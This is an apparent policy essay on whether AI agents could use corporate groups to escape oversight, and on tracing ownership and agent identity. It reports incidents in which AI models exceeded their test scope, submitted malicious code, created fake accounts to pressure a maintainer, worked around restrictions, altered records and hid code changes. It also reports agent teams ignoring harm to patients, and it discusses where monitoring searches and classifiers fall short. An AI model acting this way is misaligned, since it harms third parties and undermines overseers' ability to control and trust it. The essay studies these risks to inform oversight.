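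Adding up complaints works only if the companies are causing the same kind of harm. Suppose instead that the Polish agency collected workers' medical notes, the Italian agency used them to rank the workers, and the lender used the rankings to set its fees. Workers might never find out, and if none complained, the group's total would be zero. To find the problem, an overseer would have to trace the data from one company to the next.

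## Evidence on whether AI agents could and would do this

None of the studies, business trials and incidents described below involves an AI agent building or using a corporate group to avoid oversight. Manfred, the ClawBank agent, comes closest to having formed a company, but the public evidence doesn't show that it controls one. The case for concern therefore rests on indirect evidence from tests of related skills and from misconduct unrelated to companies.

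### Finding gaps in the law

Tax shelters are a useful comparison because many pass income or assets among several legal persons in steps that each look lawful. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) collects 36 American tax strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of suspect transactions. Public sources leave out the working details, so a tax lawyer needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and check each strategy.

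In the hardest task, a model received the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and had to devise the whole strategy. A tax expert graded the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant that the strategy would work. OpenAI's o1-preview earned a 3 on 11 of the 36 cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 7. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new, since the researchers did not find it in court decisions or IRS documents. It used a shared investment fund to give the taxpayer most of a loss and little of the matching gain.

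Models were worse at noticing when a strategy failed. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy could no longer work, then asked several newer models whether the result was at least legally arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken strategies, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. An agent with this weakness might design a clever structure, but it would also design many bad ones and couldn't reliably tell them apart.

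*Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) tested something closer to noticing that a rule covers less than its drafters thought. It defines a legal zero-day as an undiscovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption as soon as someone finds it and takes weeks or months to fix. Its example is Australia's constitution, which had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 people realized how that rule interacted with other countries' citizenship laws. The deputy prime minister had to resign, and the crisis lasted about 18 months.

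For the test, lawyers introduced flaws into existing laws through small changes, such as narrowing a definition so that a safeguard no longer covered the conduct it was meant to stop. Each model saw the original and altered versions and had to explain what had gone wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the six models at 10 percent, followed by o3 at 6.7 percent. Claude Opus 4 scored 2.2 percent. The margin of error on the top score was 13.5 points, so the ranking is unreliable. The lawyers had also shortened the laws, which probably made the flaws easier to find than they would be in practice.

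These scores come from models from 2024 and 2025. Leading models have since become much better at long chains of reasoning, so I expect considerably higher scores today.

The scores may also matter less than they seem to, because splitting work among companies doesn't require finding a new flaw in the law. Lawyers have known how to form subsidiaries for more than a century, and Meow says it takes about fifteen minutes. Skill at finding such flaws may help overseers more than evaders. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 strategies with IRS researchers but published only five. Legislators could also ask models to look for gaps in a bill before it passes. The Delaware draft, for example, doesn't clearly stop one AIC from owning another through an ordinary company.

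### Running a business

An agent that used a corporate group would also have to keep its companies running, which includes paying bills and keeping records in order. The best-known trials of this come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives AI agents real businesses to run.

In 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office as part of Project Vend, a collaboration between Anthropic and Andon Labs. The model lost money at first, partly because it sold goods below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Another AI-run machine went to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

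In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a retail shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card and $100,000, enough to cover a little over 13 months' rent. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), Luna handled hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, while human attendants greeted customers and filled the shelves. After 13 days, Luna's post *On Running a Real Business* reported growing revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a book club. By September, according to Slashdot's summary of a visitor's account, the shop had no customers during the visit and was losing money fast.

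Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a favorable account of its first two weeks. Fortune (2026) describes how the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. But Mona was worse at purchasing. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, which staff warned would probably make them explode.

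The AI store manager Luna still relied heavily on humans when it first dismissed a worker. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna recommended the dismissal after repeated warnings, but humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. The article adds that Luna had difficulty acting without a direct prompt.

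An agent that loses track of its own attendance policy would probably struggle to track what each of twelve companies had promised and to whom. Better memory tools could fix this fairly soon, so the legal arrangements in the trials may be more lasting evidence. Andon Labs signed the leases, supplied the money and, Fortune reports, legally employs the staff. Luna made many of the business decisions, but a human-run company was legally responsible for each commitment that required a legal person.

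The AI agent Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market." No AI agent can own a shop in its own name, so an investigator trying to identify the owner would have done better to check the lease than to rely on Luna's description.

### Misconduct in tests and internal use

The clearest case of an agent using false identities to get past a human check comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations.

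In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The fake accounts resemble BCCI's nominees, since in both cases one party pretended to be several to mislead the person responsible for a check. But opening an account on a website takes minutes and usually requires no proof of identity, while a company needs a registration, a bank account and usually a human name. The model had also been instructed to carry out an attack, though it attacked the wrong people. Nine runs in 43 is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent doing a company's bookkeeping would deceive anyone.

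AISI researchers later replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. An overseer may therefore learn little about what an agent will do by asking whether its plan is harmless or by reading its stated reasons. The agent's payments and contracts would be stronger evidence.

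Milder cases may be more relevant to ordinary office work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages.

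Anthropic judged the impact minimal. The link-shortening cases most resemble corporate structuring in form, because the model used an outside service to get around a rule, but it was trying to open a web page. None of the cases in these four categories involves a lasting identity, a legal entity or a plan to divide an activity among overseers.

In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic also describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript and coached a human proxy. The coaching is relevant here because forming a company and opening its bank account usually requires a human, so an agent's ability to steer a person might matter more than its ability to fill in forms.

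After models broke into outside systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring about break-ins, but the search wasn't designed to find agents that filed misleading forms or spread their purchases among affiliates.

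An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator. Even a developer examining its own model can miss a case by leaving out a set of files, and a corporate group has many more sets of files, under different owners.

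Real-time controls have a similar limit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. Registering a subsidiary is lawful and routine, so registration alone would be hard to treat as a warning sign.

### Harm that no agent intends

In the hypothetical staffing group, the agent harmed injured workers without deception because no company was responsible for looking at the group as a whole. There is now experimental evidence that teams of AI agents fail in much the same way.

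In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team running on the same model. In one task, the agents used 400 patient records to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested it on 100 more patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost of care to $1,000 per patient or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching the required 27 of 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals and had to choose how much safety to give up.

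Each team had eight coders and a project manager that divided the work. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

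More capable models didn't always do worse. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator couldn't have predicted how a team would behave on one task from a model's general ability or its record on another task.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much each change to the team improved safety, before and after accounting for those three behaviors.

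| Compared with the ordinary team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | After accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts, even when they saw harm they would have dealt with if working alone. Most of the single agent's advantage disappears once the three behaviors are taken into account, which fits this explanation, but the statistics can't prove that this caused the advantage. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the advantage for only one model.

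The safety lead was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. Combining a safety lead with a written statement of the safety goals worked most reliably, though on the news task Opus 4.6 still scored about 8 points below the single agent. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The group chat improved results on average, but the gain could have been due to chance.

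I think this is the most relevant experiment on AI agents for anyone who oversees a corporate group, although it didn't involve one. The agents worked on a single project in a shared workspace, where any coder could have run the finished software. Agents at sister companies often couldn't open each other's files, so they might notice even less. But each company in a group has its own staff, customers and legal duties, and any of these might reveal a problem. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models and gave them goals designed to conflict.

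The experiment also complicates the lesson of the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 went wrong by going beyond its assignment. The coders' mistake was to stay within theirs. Training agents to respect boundaries more strictly should reduce the first problem but could make the second worse, unless one agent or person has the job of looking across those boundaries.

### Would an agent want companies?

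There is a good argument that an agent trying to avoid oversight would stay away from companies. A company's registration, tax number and bank account leave records, usually with a human's name on them, that investigators can demand years later. Running another copy of the agent might leave only a private log. When Mythos 5 needed to look like several people, it opened several accounts, which was quicker than registering companies.

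But copies of an agent can't easily rent a shop or hire a barista. A company gives software the access to ordinary commerce that LoPucki stressed, along with enforceable contracts and large amounts of computing. An agent with a long-term goal and resources to protect could also value the barriers between companies for the same reasons human owners do.

A paper trail that runs through five registries and three banks will also deter an agent, or a person, only if somebody is likely to follow it. BCCI left a paper trail too, but for most of the bank's existence no authority put the records together.

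I find the argument that agents wouldn't use companies more convincing for short tasks. In the incidents above, models were trying to get a piece of data or a web page, and a company would not have helped. An agent running a business for years could have a use for companies, but it would normally have its operator's to work with and little reason to acquire its own in secret. If it did form more, the most likely motive would be commercial, as in Knobel's example of the shoe designer. Overseers would still face much the same problem, because the agent's activity would be spread among companies that nobody examined together. A rule that applied only to agents that meant to escape oversight would miss this case.

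### How likely each situation is

People who use a subsidiary to limit their liability for an AI don't need a capable or deceptive agent, so the experiments above have little bearing on them. Better evidence is Akey and Appel's finding that subsidiaries polluted more once their parents had stronger protection from liability. The owner of a risky agent has the same incentive, and forming a company is now cheaper. I expect some owners are already doing this, though outsiders would struggle to tell them from owners who form subsidiaries for ordinary business reasons.

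The case of one agent working across an existing group has the strongest support from research on AI itself. Firms are giving agents more work, and Srinivasan and colleagues have shown that capable agents can overlook a shared harm without intending to hide it. Field evidence is still missing, and getting it would require comparing complaints or losses in real groups before and after they deployed a common agent. Until then, it is reasonable to expect the problem but not to estimate its size.

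An agent that gathers companies for itself and uses them to avoid oversight is much less likely at present. It would need a motive that lasted for months, better business skills than Luna showed, and a way past identity checks. A willing human could remove most of the practical obstacles, but then investigators would have a person to pursue. Models are improving quickly, so lack of skill will probably be the first of these obstacles to disappear, and banks and registries will have to provide more of the protection.

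Developers could test this judgment by running a search like Anthropic's on records they already hold, looking for agents that tried to form a company, open an account or recruit a signatory without being asked. The results would be more direct evidence than any of the tests described here. Even a handful of such attempts would be a reason to take the possibility more seriously.

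## How to establish that companies and agents belong together

In the invented staffing group, the 30 complaints pointed to a common cause because one parent owned all five companies and one agent worked in all of them. A real overseer would have to prove these two facts separately, because subsidiaries of one parent may use unrelated agents, and companies with different owners may use the same agent. Investigators have much less experience tracing agents than tracing company ownership, which they have done for decades, though with large gaps.

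### Following ownership through several companies

Suppose company A owns 60 percent of B, B owns 60 percent of C, and votes and profits go with the shares. A's economic share of C is 60 percent of 60 percent, or 36 percent, which makes A look like a minority investor. But A chooses B's directors, who use B's votes to choose C's directors, so A controls C. If C owned 60 percent of a fourth company, D, A's economic share of D would be 21.6 percent, below the 25 percent at which many rules require a company to name an owner, but A would still control D. An overseer should therefore follow control one link at a time instead of relying on the multiplied percentage.

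Suppose four companies each own 20 percent of D, and one person secretly owns all four. No shareholder reaches 25 percent, so a bank that checks them one by one finds nobody to report, even though one person holds 80 percent of D. A lower threshold helps only a little. The EU's post-BCCI directive set the threshold for "close links" at 20 percent, which would catch these four companies but not five companies with 16 percent each. Rules on beneficial owners usually count indirect holdings, so an honest answer from D would name the hidden owner. To check that answer, the bank would have to find out who owns each of the four shareholders and add up the stakes.

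A public register of beneficial owners would make it much easier to establish that companies and agents belong together if the names in it were accurate. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, point out that Britain's register required no proof and listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain has since introduced identity checks. The United States has exempted its own companies from reporting their owners to the Treasury, so a search of registers will often get no further than an American LLC.

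### The Legal Entity Identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company or other organization that takes part in financial transactions. It lets a supervisor recognize the same company in different countries' records, even if its name has changed or is spelled differently. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) manages the system and publishes the data. GLEIF's *Global LEI Index* divides the data into "who is who" and "who owns whom".

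The ownership data include a company's direct and ultimate "accounting consolidating parent", according to ROC and GLEIF's *User Survey on Level 2 Data*. These parents include the company in their consolidated accounts under a control test such as the one in IFRS 10. LEI Worldwide, which helps companies register, says a company must supply consolidated accounts to prove the relationship. A company without such a parent can report an exception instead.

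The LEI would therefore handle one of the two examples well and the other badly. If A, B and C all had codes and reported correctly, C's entry would name B as its direct parent and A as its ultimate parent, whatever the multiplied percentage. But the individual behind D's four shareholders prepares no consolidated accounts, so all five companies could truthfully report that they had no consolidating parent, and nothing in the data would connect them.

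Coverage is also limited. GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report May 2026* (2026) counts 3,325,697 codes worldwide, while the US ownership law alone was meant to cover some 32 million companies. About 35 percent of the codes had lapsed because nobody had renewed them, so their details may be out of date. Only 138,210 entries, or 4 percent, had a recorded parent relationship. The report still describes parent information as complete for 94 percent of entries, apparently because it counts companies with an accepted reason for naming no parent. Coverage is growing, with new codes adding about 3 percent to the total in the second quarter of 2026, according to GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026).

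### An experiment with company-formation firms

Many people buy companies from specialist firms, which are supposed to find out who the customer is. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman report the experiment that LoPucki cites, which tested whether the firms do so. The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms around the world. The consultants said they wanted a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential, and asked what identity documents they would need. The researchers approached each firm twice, at least three months apart.

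The researchers varied the emails at random to measure the effect of each difference. Some consultants came from countries with high corruption and said they worked in government procurement, and others had possible links to terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them. Others offered to pay extra if the firm ignored the rules.

LoPucki cites results in which almost half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, generally a certified copy of a document such as a passport, and 22 percent did not ask for any identification. These percentages exclude the emails that got no reply, which were the majority. A later breakdown by Findley and colleagues covers 7,146 approaches. Of these, 4,365 got no reply, 747 a refusal, 1,418 a request for some form of identification, and 616 an offer of a company with no identification required. So about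 9 percent of all approaches produced an offer of an untraceable company.

Firms were less likely to answer customers who posed an obvious corruption risk, but those that did answer were less likely to ask for certified documents. Mentioning the rules made no difference, even with a reminder of the penalties. Offering extra money sharply reduced requests for certified identification. One firm had told the researchers in an earlier exchange that "no information is taken, so none can be given."

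Firms in tax havens were stricter than firms in OECD countries. On average, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens to get an untraceable company, but only about 10 in OECD countries. American firms ignored 78 percent of the emails, but 274 of the 660 that replied offered a company without asking for identification.

The team also published its results in journals. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013), in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, described sending requests for confidential companies to 1,264 firms in 182 countries. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, reported on 1,639 firms in 176 countries and again found worse compliance in OECD countries. These articles aren't independent confirmation, since the same researchers were involved each time.

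The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Offers that required no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of approaches, and requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. Findley and colleagues call the comparison tentative because some firms had closed, others had opened, and the second search for firms was more thorough. Still, the comparison gives no sign that a decade of new ownership rules had made untraceable companies harder to buy.

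These were offers by email, so it's unclear how many customers would have ended up with a working company and a bank account. But the offers show that a check gives little protection if the customer can try another firm. An agent could write to hundreds of firms in an afternoon, so the least careful firm would matter more than the average one. Licensing seems to help. Findley and colleagues report that in several countries that regulated these firms, the firms almost always asked for identification. They recommend licensing the firms, requiring them to collect proof of identity and auditing whether they do.

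### Thin and thick identity

Even a perfect ownership register would not show whether the agents in two companies were connected. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that bear on this question. Thin identity links an AI's action to a human who answers for it, much like a bank's identity checks on its customers. Thick identity picks out lasting agents with their own goals, which would let the law give those agents incentives directly.

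They think thin identity is necessary but not enough, and compare an agent's owner to Walmart. If an employee attacks someone, it may make sense to hold Walmart liable for careless hiring, but the law also punishes the employee, who was in the best position to prevent the attack. An agent's owner likewise can't check every decision, or there would be little point in having an agent. If a penalty makes an agent's goals harder to reach, a capable agent should take it into account, whether or not the agent feels anything.

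The penalty has to reach the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is satisfied whenever either one gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty carries on, so the law must punish both. The right number of agents therefore depends on how their goals are related, which is often hard to find out. Arbel and colleagues list six difficulties:

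- *Swarms.* An agent and the copies it starts may count as one agent or as many.
- *Cooperation across models.* Agents built on different companies' models can work toward one goal.
- *Gradual replacement.* Updates can change an agent's weights, instructions and memory until nothing of the original remains.
- *Rapid creation and deletion.* Some copies last for minutes and others for years, so one rule is unlikely to suit them all.
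- *Copying.* Someone can copy the weights alone or include the instructions and memory, and it may be unclear which copy continues the original.
- *Limits on observation.* Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, and two agents may behave alike for different reasons.

Cooperation across models and the limits on observation are probably the hardest problems for someone overseeing a corporate group. In the staffing example, the Polish agency and the lender used a model from a different developer than the other three companies did, yet all five agents acted on the same idea about injured workers.

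### The A-corp and its certificate

Arbel and colleagues propose a company for AIs, the A-corp, that is meant to provide both kinds of identity. Its human owner would give an AI manager a private key, a secret code that produces digital signatures other people can check. The manager could spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts, and issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. For example, a token could let a particular copy of an AI approve purchases of up to $100.

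A public registry would hold the information needed to check the signatures, along with the limits on each permission. Before accepting a payment order, a bank's software would confirm that the signature belonged to the A-corp and that the agent had authority for that amount. Web browsers already check websites' certificates in a similar way. Any properly signed action would legally be the A-corp's own, so the A-corp couldn't blame a subagent for overstepping. An investigator could trace a token to the manager that issued it, then to the A-corp and its owner.

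Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary use of A-corps would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check its certificate, and a money launderer may prefer not to check. They would eventually require agents that act in public to work through A-corps, and require businesses to verify them.

A signature on every contract and payment would improve thin identity, because it would be much better evidence than the invoices Enron's investigators had to rely on. But a signature proves only that someone with the key approved the action. The key could be stolen or lent, and the registered owner could be a nominee like those who held First American's shares for BCCI.

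### Whether one A-corp means one agent

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from agents' need for resources. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave full authority to an agent with different goals could lose everything, so it would share broad powers only with agents whose goals matched its own. Managers that chose badly would run out of money, and the A-corps that survived would tend to pursue a coherent set of goals.

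That is a plausible reason for the agents inside an A-corp to share goals, but agents in different A-corps may share goals too. A manager has good reason to keep rivals out of any A-corp it has, but the argument gives it no reason to have only one.

An agent may have a reason to want several A-corps. Suppose $10 million backs its activities. If one A-corp holds all of it, a $10 million judgment ends those activities. If ten A-corps with limited liability hold $1 million each, the same judgment against one of them takes only $1 million, and the other nine carry on with the same goals. Like the twins who are satisfied when either succeeds, the ten should count as one agent in law by Arbel and colleagues' own reasoning, but the registry would list them as ten.

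Arbel and colleagues answer part of this objection in a footnote. Registering and funding each A-corp would cost money, and splitting up would hinder the work, which is why AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries. This is a good reply to the fear of a separate A-corp for every running copy, but oversight can fail with far fewer companies. Toyota finds it worthwhile to have 602 subsidiaries, and the staffing group needed only five companies to hide a pattern from everyone. Arbel and colleagues also promise a response to criminals who evade the law by switching identities, but their section on objections doesn't contain one.

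The human owner also complicates the argument. According to another footnote, an owner who disliked the AI's goals could take the money out and close the A-corp. The resources are therefore only partly the AI's to protect, and the A-corp's behavior may reflect the owner's goals as much as the AI's.

The registry could still help find links between A-corps if it were designed for that. Ten A-corps with one named owner would be easy to group. It would be harder to group ten A-corps with different owners and one manager, or ten whose managers answer to the same outside agent. Tokens would help, because an A-corp could issue them to other A-corps and each grant would leave a signed record. The registry could also require each A-corp to name any other A-corp that its manager runs. An A-corp's certificate would be good evidence of who is legally responsible for an action, but much weaker evidence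 of how many agents there are.

### Identifiers for agents and their copies

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) starts from the instance, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system, instead of the company. It proposes giving each instance an ID that contains a unique code and information such as a description of the system, its past incidents, and links to the instance that created it and any it has created.

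Those links could connect agents in different companies. In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates subagents that run on several companies' systems. The phone company records each subagent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the subagents to the original agent and then to its user. Ordinary accounts and access codes wouldn't show these links, because they typically identify a customer to one service and don't track an agent across services. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might reach the same user through internet addresses, so in this case IDs might only save time.

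The lack of a recorded link between two agents is weak evidence that they are separate, because links can fail without any sophisticated trick. A user could copy the text of one session into a new one, and the new instance would have no recorded ancestor. A user could also combine two agents in software on a private computer, where the company running the agents couldn't see it. Comparing the text of a customer's sessions might reveal some missing links, but Chan and colleagues think such an intrusive step may be justified only when the stakes are high.

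The November 2026 paper *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and proposes that only registered agents be allowed to act. Its proposed system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), treats an agent and all the agents it creates as a "collection" under one responsible legal person. Each new agent would be registered under its creator from its first action, with no more authority than its creator had. The responsible person would decide in advance how many copies an agent could make and where they could run. AULA would also limit the collection's total activity, which would help with harms too small to notice in any single copy.

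Banks, airlines and other businesses in the system would refuse to deal with an unregistered copy. The paper acknowledges that someone could still run a copy of an openly available model on other hardware. The refusals would only reduce what that copy could obtain from businesses that check. The paper leaves simulations to future work, so it isn't yet known how well the system would work.

AULA's definition of a collection can also split a corporate group's agents into separate collections. If each of the five staffing companies registered its own agent, each would be the responsible person for its own collection. The registry would show five collections with separate limits, even though the agents shared instructions and records. An overseer could see them as one operation only if it combined AULA's records with data on who owns the companies, or if the parent registered as the responsible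 person for all five.

### Signs that two companies share an agent

None of these ID systems is in general use, so for now an overseer would have to rely on indirect signs. The table compares what two companies' agents might share.

| Shared feature | What it suggests | Innocent explanation | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The same people can start, stop or change both agents | A contractor runs agents for many clients | Either company, from its contract |
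| Credentials | Whoever holds one key can act for both companies | Both use the same IT provider, or someone stole the key | Banks and other services that accept the key |
| Payment source | One party pays for both agents | A reseller or bookkeeper pays many clients' bills | Banks, cloud providers and AI developers |
| Memory | What one agent learns can affect the other | Both companies subscribe to the same data service | Whoever stores the memory |
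| Instructions | One person or team sets both agents' goals | Both companies bought the same template | The operators, and sometimes the developer |
| Model weights | Very little | Thousands of unrelated firms use the same model | The developer or host |

Shared credentials and shared memory are probably the most informative evidence, because each lets one company's agent affect the other company. If a lender's agent can read notes that an agency's agent wrote an hour earlier, the two are in practice working together, whoever owns them. Shared operators and payments are more useful for identifying which humans to approach. Similar instructions are stronger evidence if they change together. Two companies might buy the same template, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual edit on the same afternoon unless one source controls both.

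Shared model weights are weak evidence that two companies have a common controller, because many firms use the same few models. Suppose one pair of companies in every 1,000 has a common controller, 40 percent of all companies use a particular popular model, and 90 percent of the affiliates of a company that uses it also use it. If both companies in a pair use the model, the odds that they have a common controller are multiplied by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. The probability rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 445.

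A shared private key would be strong evidence of a link. Suppose 30 percent of linked pairs share one, but only 1 in 100,000 unrelated pairs does. Finding a shared key would then multiply the odds of a link by 30,000, raising its probability from about 0.1 percent to about 97 percent. These figures are invented, and an overseer would need real ones before relying on such a calculation, but they show why a sign is stronger evidence when it is rarer among unrelated companies. Different model weights are poor evidence that two agents are separate, since one operator can easily use several models.

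An overseer should also avoid counting the same fact twice. If one contractor runs both agents, it may also pay for them and write their instructions, so the shared operator, payer and author could all have the same innocent explanation.

### Privacy and mistaken links

Searching for links means comparing so many pairs of companies that even a very accurate test will make mistakes. Among 10,000 companies there are almost 50 million possible pairs. Suppose 2,000 pairs really share an agent, and the test finds 90 percent of them but wrongly links one unrelated pair in 100,000. It would produce 1,800 true links and about 500 false ones, so more than a fifth of the links would be wrong. A single false link between companies in two large groups can also cause software that follows every link to treat both groups as one.

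A mistaken link could make a small business lose its bank account or answer for a stranger's conduct. Chan and colleagues warn that someone could use another person's ID for an attack, and that an innocent user may lack the money or expertise to prove their innocence. They advise investigators not to rely on an ID alone or treat it as conclusive. The same caution should apply to a shared payment source or matching instructions. An automated match is a good reason to ask questions, but an overseer should have a second, independent kind of evidence before treating companies as one.

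Companies should also be able to see and dispute a link. The LEI system already lets people challenge an entry they think is wrong. In May 2026 GLEIF received 3,692 challenges and closed 3,699, after four days on average. About two-thirds of the closed challenges led to an update, which suggests the procedure corrects many real errors. Disputes about agents would often take longer, because the evidence might be in private logs.

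The records needed to trace agents would also reveal a lot about the people who use them. Timestamps and lists of an agent's contacts might identify its user even if the records don't name them. Businesses could follow an ID from one service to another, much as advertisers follow people with cookies, and a government could demand the database that connects IDs to users. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials of IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use services.

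Overseers can reduce these risks by disclosing that companies or agents are linked without naming the people behind them. Arbel and colleagues compare the A-corp's certificate to a credit card, where the shop learns that the card is valid and investigators can obtain the holder's identity through legal process. AULA would similarly keep personal names and commercial terms out of its public record. A registry could give every company in a group the same number, so a bank or regulator could add up their activity without learning who owns them. Some authority would still have to verify the ownership behind each number, since a group that registered under two numbers would look like two groups.

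## What consolidated supervision of AI agents would require

Evidence that five companies share an owner and an agent is useful only if some authority has to examine the companies together and can act on what it finds. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York don't give any authority that job. Most of the necessary powers already exist in laws on banking, competition, data protection, auditing and securities trading, so a legislature could borrow the eight requirements below from those laws.

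### Which companies and agents to include

The supervisor needs a legal definition of which companies belong to the group. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which regulates the largest online platforms, offers a good model. It applies to an "undertaking", which includes every company linked by direct or indirect control. Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence, so a parent can't escape the rules by showing that it doesn't use its influence over a subsidiary.

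Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a firm that meets the size thresholds must notify the European Commission. If it fails to do so and then withholds information the Commission requests, the Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper using whatever information it has. An AI supervisor would need the same power, or a corporate group could delay supervision by refusing to disclose its structure.

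A contractor may run one agent for companies with different owners, so common ownership doesn't capture every link that matters. The group's boundary could also include an outside company whose agent shares credentials or memory with an agent in the group. Sharing a supplier or a model shouldn't be enough. Otherwise the supervisor could end up treating hundreds of unrelated companies as one group, and adding up their figures, just because they use the same contractor.

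However control is defined, an owner can lie about it, as BCCI's nominees did, so the supervisor would still need bank checks, ownership registers and inspections to find out who belongs in the supervised group.

### One lead supervisor

In banking, the home supervisor is responsible for supervising the whole group. EU data protection law has a similar arrangement, which may suit AI better because it covers every kind of business. The authority in the country of a company's main European office leads on its cross-border cases and must show the other authorities its draft decision. If they object and the lead authority won't change the draft, a board of all the national authorities decides. In an emergency, another authority can impose measures in its own country for up to three months.

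These limits are the best answer to the worry that a lead supervisor would have too much power. One authority would collect the information, but others could overrule it or act before it did, and courts could review its orders. The limits would also slow cases down. Ireland is the lead supervisor for many American technology companies, and other authorities and campaigners have complained for years about how long its cases take.

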